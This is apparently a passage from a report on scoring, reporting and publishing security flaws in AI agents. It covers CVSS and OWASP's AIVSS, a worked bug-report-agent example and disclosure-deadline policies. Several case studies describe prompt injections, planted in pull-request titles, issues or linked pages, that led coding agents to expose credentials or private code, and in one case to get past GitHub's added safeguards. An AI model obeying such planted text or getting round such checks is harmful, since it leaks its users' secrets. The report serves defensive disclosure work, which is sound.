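Assessors also have to choose which permission setting to score. FIRST's *User Guide* for CVSS 3.1, the previous version, told them to assume whatever configuration the attack needs, as long as it is reasonable, and gave deliberately disabling security features as its example of an unreasonable one. By that standard, a vendor could refuse to score an attack that works only when the user has turned off permission prompts. But Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions, which makes it hard to dismiss that setting as unreasonable.

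*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) used CVSS and three other methods to score 56 attacks against language models, including jailbreaks, injections and model theft. The scores barely varied between types of attack, and the paper concludes that the metrics are inadequate for such attacks. But it scored attacks on models, and the severity of an injection depends mostly on the product around the model. Any method that leaves out the product's tools and permissions will have trouble distinguishing an injection that makes a chatbot rude from one that lets an attacker steal a database.

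### OWASP's proposal

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to include those features of the product. OWASP released the current draft on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

OWASP starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to how much power the agent has. The assessor scores ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, contact with other agents, and self-modification. The calculation then has three steps:

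1. Subtract the CVSS score from 10 to find how much room is left.
2. Multiply that room by the sum of the factors divided by 10, and by a threat multiplier. The multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. Add the result to the CVSS score.
3. Multiply the total by 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, or 0.67 if they are strong.

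In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factors add up to 6.5. The increase is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which raises the final score to 7.1 and the flaw's severity from low to high. OWASP sensibly advises restricting the agent's powers when they account for most of the score, because patching the underlying flaw won't help much.

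The example also shows how easily assessors can misapply CVSS to agents. OWASP marked user interaction as active because the attacker has to converse with the assistant. But that metric concerns people other than the attacker, and nobody else takes part. The correct value would have given a higher starting score.

A more serious weakness is that the formula bunches scores near the top of the scale. The ten factors describe the agent, so they are often much the same for every flaw in it. If all ten are at their maximum and attackers are already using the flaws, every flaw scores 10 before mitigation, even a trivial one. Of OWASP's ten examples, three are critical under CVSS and seven under AIVSS. This bunching can make it harder for a security team with limited time to identify its worst problems.

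### Scoring the bug-report agent

In the original design of the bug-report agent, a stranger's report can lead the agent to steal or destroy private code. The attack comes over the network and needs no special conditions. It also needs no real privileges, because anyone can open a free account. The attacker can take over the container and read, change or delete the code in the private repositories, so all six damage metrics are high.

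The agent runs unattended in one setting, while in the other an employee must approve every action. The CVSS scores come from published examples with the same values. The first example is in *Worked Examples*, a guide to scoring real vulnerabilities, and the second is in OWASP's document.

| Step | Unattended | Every action approved |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | None | Active |
| CVSS base score | 10.0 | 9.4 |
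| Room left below 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum of agent factors | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Increase | 0 | 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 0.32 |
| AIVSS score before mitigation | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The unattended agent scores the maximum for autonomy, tools, control by natural language, unpredictability and self-modification, which in OWASP's scheme includes running code. It scores half the maximum for context, opacity and memory, and zero for identity and contact with other agents. Requiring approval reduces its autonomy score to zero. Another assessor could reasonably choose different values, but the first score would still be 10.0 because there is no room to increase it. The agent's overly broad token, perhaps its worst feature, adds nothing to the identity score because the agent always uses the same token.

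Both settings are critical under both systems. That seems about right if the employee approves almost everything, but much too harsh if the employee reads each command carefully. AIVSS can reflect this difference in its mitigation step, but the result then depends mostly on the assessor's judgement. The approved setting scores 9.7 if the assessor rates approval as a weak protection, 8.1 if partial and 6.5 if strong, so the same flaw can be critical, high or medium. The two lower scores are also below the CVSS score of 9.4, although OWASP describes CVSS as the floor.

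Removing permissions has little effect on the CVSS score. Suppose the agent runs unattended, but the company has cut off its access to private code and the network. The attacker can still take over the container. If we treat the public tracker as part of the same system, the damage stays within that system, and OWASP gives 9.3 for a flaw with those values. That score is almost the same as when the company adds approval instead, even though the attacker can no longer reach the private code.

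The base score is so high because complete control of a disposable container counts the same as complete control of a valuable server. The company can correct for this with the environmental metrics, by recording that damage to the container would do it little harm. An outside tester usually can't, because only the company knows what the container holds and how easily it can be replaced.

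## Reporting a flaw to the vendors responsible

An outside tester can confirm a flaw, measure how often the attack works and score its severity, but usually can't repair the product. In coordinated disclosure, the tester reports the flaw privately to those who can, then publishes it after an agreed or announced time. This process is much older than AI agents, and it works best when one company owns the flaw and its engineers see the same behaviour the tester saw. Neither condition is guaranteed with an agent.

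### From first contact to credit

The tester first has to find someone to tell. Many companies list a security contact in a security.txt file on their website, and open-source projects often put one in the code repository. Others take reports through a bounty platform such as HackerOne. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at more than a third of the AI vendors they examined. In that case, the tester can ask the company's support staff for a security contact without describing the flaw, since many people may be able to read the support ticket.

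The report should explain what an attacker could do, how to reproduce the attack and when the tester hopes to publish. The vendor acknowledges the report and tries to reproduce the attack. If it succeeds, it rates the flaw's severity, which usually affects how soon engineers start on a fix. The tester can dispute the rating, and should ask to test the fix before the vendor releases it.

When the fix is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and what users should do. It should include a CVE identifier, so that security teams' scanners can find affected copies. Many large vendors can assign these identifiers for their own products. If the vendor can't, the tester can ask another organisation that the CVE Program has authorised. The advisory normally credits the people who found the flaw, which matters to researchers whose reputation brings them work.

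The process can take anywhere from days to most of a year. Anthropic fixed one of Rehberger's findings in Claude Code in 11 days. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Varonis reported CoSnitch, a chain of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot, in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it about eight months later, on August 18, 2026. By comparison, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a 30-day window for high and critical flaws.

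### What a report about an agent should contain

A version number and a list of steps are often enough to report a conventional bug. A report about an agent needs more, because a prompt injection may not recur when the vendor follows the steps.

Suppose the company with the bug-report agent bought its harness from another firm. The tester put hostile text on a linked web page, and in 12 of 200 runs the agent included private code in a public reply. The tester now reports this to the harness vendor. The report might contain the following.

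| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A stranger can make the agent publish private code |
| Versions | The exact model, harness and container image, with the date of each run |
| Settings | Unsupervised, with the default permissions and a list of connected tools |
| Path | Bug report, linked page, prompt, private repository, public reply |
| Result | 12 successes in 200 runs, each from a clean snapshot |
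| Failed runs | The agent never opened the link in 150 and ignored the hostile text in 38 |
| Evidence | A marker string from an invented private file, visible in the public reply |
| Failed control | No successes in another 200 runs with a token that couldn't read private code |
| Action log | Every prompt, tool call, approval and outgoing request, with session identifiers |
| Not tested | Other models, and the setting in which a person approves each action |

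If an attack works 6% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 54% chance of never seeing it work. The tester should tell the vendor that it takes about 50 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

The breakdown of failed runs can save much of that effort. The agent read the hostile page in only 50 runs, and the attack worked in 12 of those, or 24%. An engineer who makes sure the agent opens the link will probably see the leak within about ten attempts.

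The vendor can use session identifiers to check the tester's log against any of its own records it still has. This check matters more now that a language model can easily write a plausible log of a run that never took place.

The full log also contains the text of the attack. Many companies now use AI to sort incoming reports, and a tester who pastes a working attack into the form may hijack that AI. It is safer to describe the attack in ordinary words and put its text in a separate, clearly labelled file. The tester should also remove any real passwords or keys from the log.

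### When several companies share a flaw

At least four companies could have prevented the leak in this example. The model's developer could train the model to resist the hostile page. The harness vendor could block public replies in any run that has opened private files. The code host could offer tokens limited to one repository, and the company running the agent could use one.

A sensible rule is to send the full report to whoever can stop the attack without relying on the model's judgement. If the code host already offers narrow tokens and the harness works with them, the company has misconfigured its agent and can fix the problem the same day. If the harness requires a token that covers every repository, its vendor has built a dangerous product and should get the full report. The model's developer should also be told, because the hostile text may work in other products, but shouldn't be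 the only one told. A company that hears only that "the model was fooled" might wait for a better model and leave the token as it is.

Shared standards make responsibility harder to assign. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP, the protocol Anthropic introduced. The researchers got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services, for example, but did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. The headline therefore names the wrong company, because each program's developer has to repair it. Still, if many independent developers make the same mistake with a protocol, its maintainers should be told, because a safer default could prevent further cases.

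Several vendors can also make the same mistake independently. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Wiz disclosed in July 2026. The flaw involved symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another location, and it bypassed the step where the user approves an action. A researcher reporting a flaw like this has to find a contact at each of the six vendors and reconcile their schedules.

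The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, can help when a flaw affects several vendors. It can find a contact at each company, bring them into a shared discussion, propose a common publication date and assign CVEs. Its public notices list each vendor's status, so customers can see who has fixed the flaw and who hasn't replied. It also helps when a single vendor doesn't answer. But it can't force a company to fix anything, and each company that joins the discussion increases the risk that the details will leak.

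### Aonan Guan's three cases

The security researcher Aonan Guan showed in 2025 and 2026 that one kind of injection could steal credentials through agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University and named the attack "Comment and Control", according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. All three agents worked with GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs in response to events in a code repository, and they read text that other people had written in the repository.

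The fullest account of what happened is The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. In each case, hostile text in the repository led the agent to reveal a secret:

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Guan put instructions in the title of a pull request. The agent ran commands that exposed credentials and included the output in its review, which the tool posted as a comment.
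- Google's Gemini CLI Action helps to handle issues, GitHub's name for bug reports and requests. Text that posed as trusted content led the agent to publish its own access key in a comment on the issue.
- GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code to resolve an issue. Guan hid instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display to human readers, and the agent followed them once a developer had assigned it the issue.

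The first two agents published the stolen secret themselves, so the attacker needed no server to receive it. Copilot had more protection. Guan's post of April 15, 2026, which ThreatCluster republished, describes three safeguards that GitHub had added outside the model: filtering what the agent could read from its environment, scanning for secrets and restricting network access. Guan got past all three, so the attack exposed weaknesses in ordinary software as well as in the model.

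*Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub, by default, withholds secrets from jobs started by a pull request from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository. An outsider could therefore use the attack on Anthropic's tool only where a project had chosen a riskier setup. This default applies to pull requests, but the other two attacks began with an issue.

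Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. Guan confirmed it could. In November, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 (critical) and paid $100. GitHub first called the Copilot finding a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Guan's post lists Google's payment as $1,337 and names five people whom Google credited, though The Next Web describes the payment as undisclosed.

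The Next Web reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE. Anthropic did add to the security advice in its documentation, which would help new users, but someone who had installed the tool months earlier would have had little reason to reread that page.

The Next Web's account is otherwise a little too harsh. It refers to flaws that are "already being exploited in the wild", but gives no example of anyone other than researchers using these three attacks. It also attributes the silence partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing such flaws. But it mentions three CVEs for an Anthropic MCP server that attackers could exploit through hostile repositories, so the existing system can clearly handle some flaws in agents.

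At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the firm Novee Security presented two flaws that let outsiders run Claude Code in repositories they had no access to, and in some cases expose secrets from the build pipeline. Anthropic answered that the product was working as designed, according to the Korean news report *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026). *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) lists agents from Google and OpenAI among those with critical flaws disclosed at the conference. As in Tenable's dispute with Microsoft, "as designed" is a good answer only if the people who installed the product understood the design.

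### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026 the security firm Air published a flaw in how coding agents install plugins. It had little to do with persuading models. The agents install plugins from marketplaces, catalogues that list where to find each plugin's code. A plugin's owner could replace harmless code with malicious code after someone has reviewed it. To prevent this, a marketplace can pin the plugin to a commit, an exact snapshot of the code with its own 40-character identifier. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

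According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned snapshot, but none checked what it had received. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. A malicious plugin could then do anything on the computer that the agent's user could.

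AIR calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to do anything during the attack. But the victim must have a plugin from a repository that the attacker controls, which is a real but modest obstacle. In earlier research, AIR found 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that someone could hijack by taking over the repositories behind them.

The fix is one line of code, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell*. After fetching the plugin, the agent compares the code on disk with the pin and stops if they don't match. This check has to be in the agent. A marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support. It also wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, which has a slightly different version of the flaw.

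AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27.

| Product | Response | What the vendor's own pages told users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released June 16 | Nine release notes, none of which mentions the flaw |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR checked on August 12 | A line in the list of changes about verifying plugin checkouts |
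| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Documentation that describes pinned plugins as immune to this kind of change |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, as Google confirmed on August 4 | Google was moving consumer users to a different product, Antigravity CLI |

GitHub had the weakest position of the four in September, because its documentation promised the protection that had failed. A company that relied on that promise had reason to think its reviewed plugins were safe. Google's decision is easier to defend, since few vendors maintain a product they are retiring. But it leaves anyone who keeps using Gemini CLI with a permanent flaw, so those users most need a clear warning.

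AIR has an interest in making the flaw sound important, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were not affected. It describes Plugin4Shell as the first supply chain vulnerability for AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier work on hijacked skills. The central finding doesn't depend on such claims, because Anthropic confirmed its fix to the researchers and OpenAI's changelog describes the missing check.

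The dates also show why a common schedule helps. OpenAI's fix was available at least five weeks before AIR published, and in that time a knowledgeable reader of the changelog could have guessed the flaw in the older version and tried the same attack on Copilot. Anthropic's silence in June may have protected users of the other three products, but that was no longer a reason to stay silent after AIR published the details on September 17.

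By the next day, no vendor had published an advisory and the flaw had no CVE, according to a report in The Hacker News that Digital Matters cites. Digital Matters found no advisory or CVE in the pages it checked later that month. The flaw should probably have had four CVEs, since each vendor could fix its product independently.

The difficulty of fixing models can't be the whole explanation for the missing advisories. A vendor can argue that an injection like Guan's has no definite fix, so there is nothing to announce. But Plugin4Shell had a fix that engineers could write in a minute and test conclusively, and when two vendors released it, their users heard almost as little as users had heard about Guan's attacks. Other AI projects do publish advisories. In June 2026 vLLM, a program for running language models, had a similar flaw, in which a pinned installation could load code that nobody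 had pinned. GCVE's *Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity* records that an advisory for it appeared on GitHub that month.

### When a flaw needs a CVE and an advisory

The argument for announcing such flaws is short:

1. Some flaws leave users at risk until they do something, such as update the product, change a setting or replace a stolen key.
2. Users can't do this if they don't know about the flaw, and large companies rely on scanners that look for CVEs.
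3. The vendor knows best which versions are affected and what users should do.
4. So the vendor should publish an advisory with a CVE whenever users have to act.

Under the CVE rules, a flaw should get an identifier if it could cause significant harm or requires action from anyone other than the vendor.

Many AI products run on the vendor's servers, so a fix reaches every customer at once without any action on their part. Customers may still want to know whether someone stole data before the fix. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft patched CoSnitch on its own servers and still gave it a CVE. The flaw had remained open for about eight months after Varonis reported it, so customers had good reason to check their logs.

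The objection fails for software that users install and keep at a chosen version. Claude Code updates itself for many users, but some companies turn that off so that they can test each release. Security teams often pin tools that run in GitHub Actions to block malicious updates, but this also blocks fixes until someone changes the pin. A company that pinned Claude Code at version 2.1.178 and read the next release's notes would have found nothing to suggest that the update was urgent. The objection best fits Copilot Agent among Guan's three cases, because GitHub runs it as a service.

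The other objection is that no version counts as "fixed" when the weakness lies in the model. If the vendor marks every version as vulnerable, scanners will flag the product for ever and security teams will learn to ignore the warning.

Like the mechanism view, this objection is broadly right about models but wrong about products. For example, a new version of Anthropic's review tool could keep credentials out of the agent's reach or check the output before posting it. Engineers can test either change, and it would still work even if the model were fooled again.

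When updating won't help, an advisory may be the only protection a vendor can offer. Even without a fixed version, vendors could have used an advisory to tell users to require approval before an outsider's pull request starts the tool, give the tool credentials with as few permissions as possible, and replace any credentials that might have leaked.

A company can pin the version of an agent's harness, but the model behind it usually runs on the vendor's servers and may change. The same version of the harness could then become easier or harder to attack. An advisory for an agent should therefore state which model the vendor tested and when, and should call a version "fixed" only if the repair doesn't depend on the model.

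The CVE also has to name the product that people run. In December 2025 Anthropic published CVE-2025-66479 for a flaw in its sandbox library. The record listed the library but not Claude Code, which used it, and Claude Code's release notes described the change as a correction to network settings. A security team that searched for Claude Code would have missed the flaw.

### The load on the people who read reports

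Before a vendor can do any of this, someone has to decide which reports are genuine, a job known as triage. AI has made triage much harder. Some of the earliest figures come from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In July 2025 the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports were worthless text generated by AI, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Three or four people spent at least half an hour on each report, so the team put in at least 30 hours of combined work for every real vulnerability. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

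Google and GitHub have also had to restrict submissions, but not all of the extra reports are bad. HackerOne said in 2025 that automated agents had submitted more than 560 valid reports on its platform. According to tl;dr sec's summary of his views, the bug bounty hunter Luke Stephens argues that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can now find critical bugs that once took years of experience. The supply of bugs has therefore grown faster than companies' demand for them, and payments have fallen. Stephens also worries that talented people could be shut out because they can't afford the hundreds or thousands of dollars a month that the best hunters now spend on models.

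A large number of valid reports is harder to handle than a large number of false ones, because better filters won't reduce the work. Alt Security told Matthews in November 2026 that vendors had released fixes for the five MCP-related flaws it had publicly identified. Many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed.

Reports about agents make extra work for triage staff, who can't dismiss an attack after one failed attempt. If a vendor received 100 false reports of injections and tried each one 50 times, it would waste 5,000 runs. It could avoid most of them by asking for session identifiers and the number of failed runs before trying to reproduce an attack. An honest tester already has both, and the vendor can check the identifiers against its own records in seconds. But a vendor shouldn't insist on a high success rate, because an attacker can keep trying.

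## When to publish a flaw, and how much to reveal

A vendor with a long queue of reports may take months to deal with any one of them. Meanwhile, the tester knows about a danger that the product's users don't. Publishing the flaw would warn users, but it would also inform anyone who wants to attack them.

### Three positions

At one extreme, the tester reports the flaw privately to the vendor, and the public learns about it only if the vendor agrees. OpenAI comes close to this with flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timeline and usually allows publication only with explicit consent. There are exceptions, for example when attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond.

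Coordinated disclosure with a deadline also begins with a private report, but the tester sets a date for making the details public. The vendor has until then to write a fix and may get a short extension, but can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

Immediate full disclosure is the other extreme. The tester publishes everything at once, so the vendor, its users and attackers all learn about the flaw at the same time.

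Many companies call private reporting "responsible disclosure", with or without a deadline. A 2010 Google post, excerpted in Linux Today's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, describes it as telling the vendor privately and publishing once the vendor has dealt with the flaw "at some later date". The name implies that anyone who publishes sooner is irresponsible, which is what people disagree about. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, calls the term morally loaded in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. Valsorda also recalls that companies once responded to honest reports with legal threats, and credits the full disclosure movement with teaching them to behave better.

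The name "coordinated disclosure" is more neutral but ambiguous. Some people use it only when the vendor chooses the date, while Anthropic uses it for a policy with a deadline.

### The case for a deadline

The argument for deadlines has three premises: vendors delay unless someone presses them, other people will find the same flaw in the meantime, and users can protect themselves once they know about it. If all three are true, a tester should set a publication date at the start and keep to it even if there is no fix.

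The best evidence that vendors delay comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. According to its policy FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025), its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. With a 90-day deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, counting those fixed in a short grace period. There was no comparison group, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons, but the difference is large.

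The objection to this premise is that some developers can't go any faster. PiunikaWeb (2025) describes a dispute between Google and the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a widely used video and audio toolkit, over whether a rich company should use AI to find flaws and then pressure an unpaid project. The volume of reports has grown since then. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, so the share should rise. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that he had about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something worth looking at.

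A disclosure deadline can get a company to prioritise a fix, but it helps only if someone has time to write one. Most leading agents come from companies with plenty of engineers, so deadlines suit them fairly well. Deadlines are less useful for the small open-source plugins those agents use, whose volunteer maintainers have limited time and probably need a suggested patch more.

The second premise, that someone else will find the flaw, has become much more plausible. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reports that independent groups using language models have found the same flaws during a single embargo, while everyone involved had agreed to keep the flaw secret. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes a case from that autumn involving PHP, a programming language used by a great many websites. The security firm Calif reported a serious flaw on August 11, and another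 firm, Wiz, followed on August 24. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause and sent more ways to exploit it on September 18.

Stanley objects that finding flaws with AI models is slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find the same flaw with the same model amounts to saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. That is a fair warning against treating every flaw as public. PHP also attracts far more attention than an obscure agent plugin, where a flaw might go unnoticed for years. A contributor to a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) usefully suggests that duplicate reports may be a sign to drop the embargo and fix the flaw faster.

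The third premise is the weakest. Users often can't do much about an unfixed flaw except stop using the product, and attackers are likely to read about it first. Project Zero responds in its FAQ that its reports usually describe only one part of a longer attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found a flaw of their own. That answer depended on the work taking a lot of effort, and in November 2026 Project Zero itself argued that AI had greatly reduced that effort.

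There is also some evidence that public descriptions of flaws help attackers. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, and 7% when it didn't. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and a current one would probably do much better without descriptions, but knowing where to look probably still helps.

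The case for publishing how an attack works therefore rests mainly on the first two premises, that the prospect of publication makes capable vendors hurry and that secrecy may not last long anyway. The third supports telling users what to do, but not telling everyone how the attack works.

These premises don't justify immediate full disclosure either. Even if a skilled attacker could find the flaw this week, publishing it today would also give it to less skilled attackers before the vendor could respond.

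### Two new policies

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure windows. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out Project Zero's, and Anthropic published its own three days later. The table also draws on the full text of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | Project Zero, November 13 | Anthropic, November 16 |
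|---|---|---|
| Window | 90 days, falling to 60 on February 2, 2027 and 30 on January 3, 2028 | 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from January 1, 2027 |
| Extra time for users to install a patch | None | Usually 30 days before full technical details |
| Extension if a fix is nearly ready | None | 14 days on request |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | Google's separate policy, with a 7-day deadline | 7 days, with 7 more if the maintainer is working on a fix |
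| Effect of severity | None | Determines the window |
| Other exceptions | Details already public, a vendor's request to publish, and rare cases such as some hardware flaws | Software that is hard to update, changes to shared standards, and patterns that affect many projects |

Project Zero will publish on the deadline whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Previously, a vendor that met the 90-day deadline got another 30 days for users to install the patch. Silvanovich argues that this extra time has become meaningless because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, and may hurt users by creating a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

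The gradual schedule is a concession to vendors. They warned that an abrupt change would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. An abrupt change might also lead companies to fix Project Zero's findings before more serious flaws reported by others, or to give up on the deadlines.

Anthropic gives similar reasons. It no longer believes the two assumptions behind its old 90-day window, that fixes move at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug. But it has had trouble keeping to deadlines itself. When it announced the change, it had still not published some high- and critical-severity flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

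The two organisations disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so it shouldn't affect the deadline. That seems a little too strong, because attackers presumably search hardest where the rewards are greatest. A shorter deadline for the worst flaws also encourages a maintainer with 40 reports to start with those.

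Anthropic's approach gives people a reason to argue about the rating. Open Source Security (2026) points out that a lower severity makes it easier for a company to postpone or avoid a fix. Under Anthropic's policy, a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium instead of high gains 15 days, and Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. This drawback is modest, and probably worth accepting for the better priorities.

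Both policies cover flaws that these teams find, mostly in other people's software, not flaws that outsiders report in Gemini or Claude Code. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers reports about the company's own internet-facing systems, asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic has given them written notice. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but the policy sets no maximum wait, even though Anthropic gives most maintainers 30 or 45 days when it finds flaws in their software.

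### How long a secret lasts

In August 2026 Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, publicly proposed a patch for a flaw in how the library handled file paths. Within about ten minutes, a website running on the library received requests that tried the same kind of attack. Automated scanners send such requests all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is better evidence of how quickly a flaw can be exploited. Before the patch was public, an AI agent told only roughly what to look for found several related problems, and it took less than a minute to produce a working attack on a local server.

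The PHP embargo failed in a similar way. The flaws' CVE identifiers leaked on October 20, so the project brought its release forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of the attack. The next morning Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the patch in confidence, shipped it more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that attackers were already using the flaw, though the PHP Foundation said it had found no working public exploit. Lorenc also said that Chainguard's staff had found the same bugs with a leading model the night after one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming.

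The PHP case casts some doubt on another of Project Zero's ideas. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero began publishing the name of the affected product and the deadline, but no details, within about a week of reporting a flaw. Its FAQ argues that such a notice isn't materially useful to attackers. In the PHP case, however, a hint of about that size seems to have been enough for one skilled team.

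Red Hat's *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), by contrast, argues that AI's speed can't replace a process driven by people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish. Experts still have to confirm each finding, judge its real impact, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software. They can coordinate that work only if they trust one another.

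Red Hat sells this kind of help, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it also has some evidence. Red Hat says a flaw called Copy Fail had produced 1,132 support cases by noon on May 12, 2026, and that many of them involved problems no standard answer could cover. For instance, some customers depended on old applications that tend to break when patched.

Red Hat prefers short embargoes, of less than 30 days. It disagrees with Project Zero about whether people should be able to adjust the date. Project Zero wants a rule that software can apply automatically, but such a rule can't account for the customer whose application breaks. For a tester with one flaw to report, it makes sense to set the date at the start and allow one short extension if the vendor is clearly making progress.

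### Bargury's objection

This reasoning applies easily to ordinary software flaws in an agent's harness. Plugin4Shell had a one-line fix, so its four vendors had a definite task to finish by the deadline. It is less clear what a deadline would achieve for prompt injection, which may have no definite fix.

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025), Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, argues that reporting each successful injection privately does users more harm than good. Blocking one prompt protects hardly anyone, because researchers will find another, often on the same day. When the vendor announces a fix, customers relax, even though an attacker who takes control of the agent can still do anything the agent can. The risk comes from a design trade-off between power and safety, which users can't judge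 unless someone shows them what can go wrong.

Bargury would treat injections like malware. Researchers who find a new virus share it with other defenders as soon as possible, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Bargury reserves private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can correct.

When many differently worded prompts exploit the same overly broad access token, the tester should report the token as the flaw, because a vendor that blocked only those prompts and declared the problem fixed would mislead its customers.

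The premise that nobody can fix injection is weaker now than in early 2025, when a tester could reasonably expect to find another working prompt on the same day. Published tests of the best current agents often involve hundreds of failed attempts, so a successful attack on a strong model is rare enough to be worth reporting. Developers have made some of this progress by training models on new attacks, which means a private report can help even when it concerns only a prompt's wording. OpenAI accepts reports of reliable injections through its safety bounty.

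The comparison with malware is also imperfect. Bargury notes that defenders actually publish the malware's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, which security software can use to recognise an exact copy. A hash of an injection would be almost useless for detection because changing a single word changes the hash. To let others recognise the attack, researchers would have to publish the text, which attackers could also use.

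### Publishing after a private report

Rehberger took a middle course with the Month of AI Bugs by reporting the flaws privately and then publishing them together. Some vendors fixed their products within days, while others ignored the reports for months or stopped answering, according to Embrace the Red. Some flaws were still unfixed when the series began.

Rehberger went public partly because some vendors seemed unsure how to handle prompt injection but kept adding risky features. Rehberger also wanted to give developers and testers examples to learn from, and to help users see through marketing for products that may be impossible to secure at present. Users could then start asking vendors whether such a product can be secure at all.

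These are good reasons to publish the flaws. A user whose vendor has stopped answering gains nothing from further silence, and customers can't press for a safer design if they don't know about the problem. Readers of the series could also easily see that competing products had the same mistakes, which a vendor reading only its own reports would have missed.

The usual objection to publishing working attack text is that it helps attackers before users can respond, and this objection is more persuasive for agents than for most software. Project Zero defends publishing its demonstration code by arguing that attackers would nearly always need to do a lot more work to use it. An injection that makes an agent leak private files may need almost no extra work, because someone with no technical skill can paste it into a web page or a bug report. Many of the agent's users won't read the researcher's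 post for weeks, if ever.

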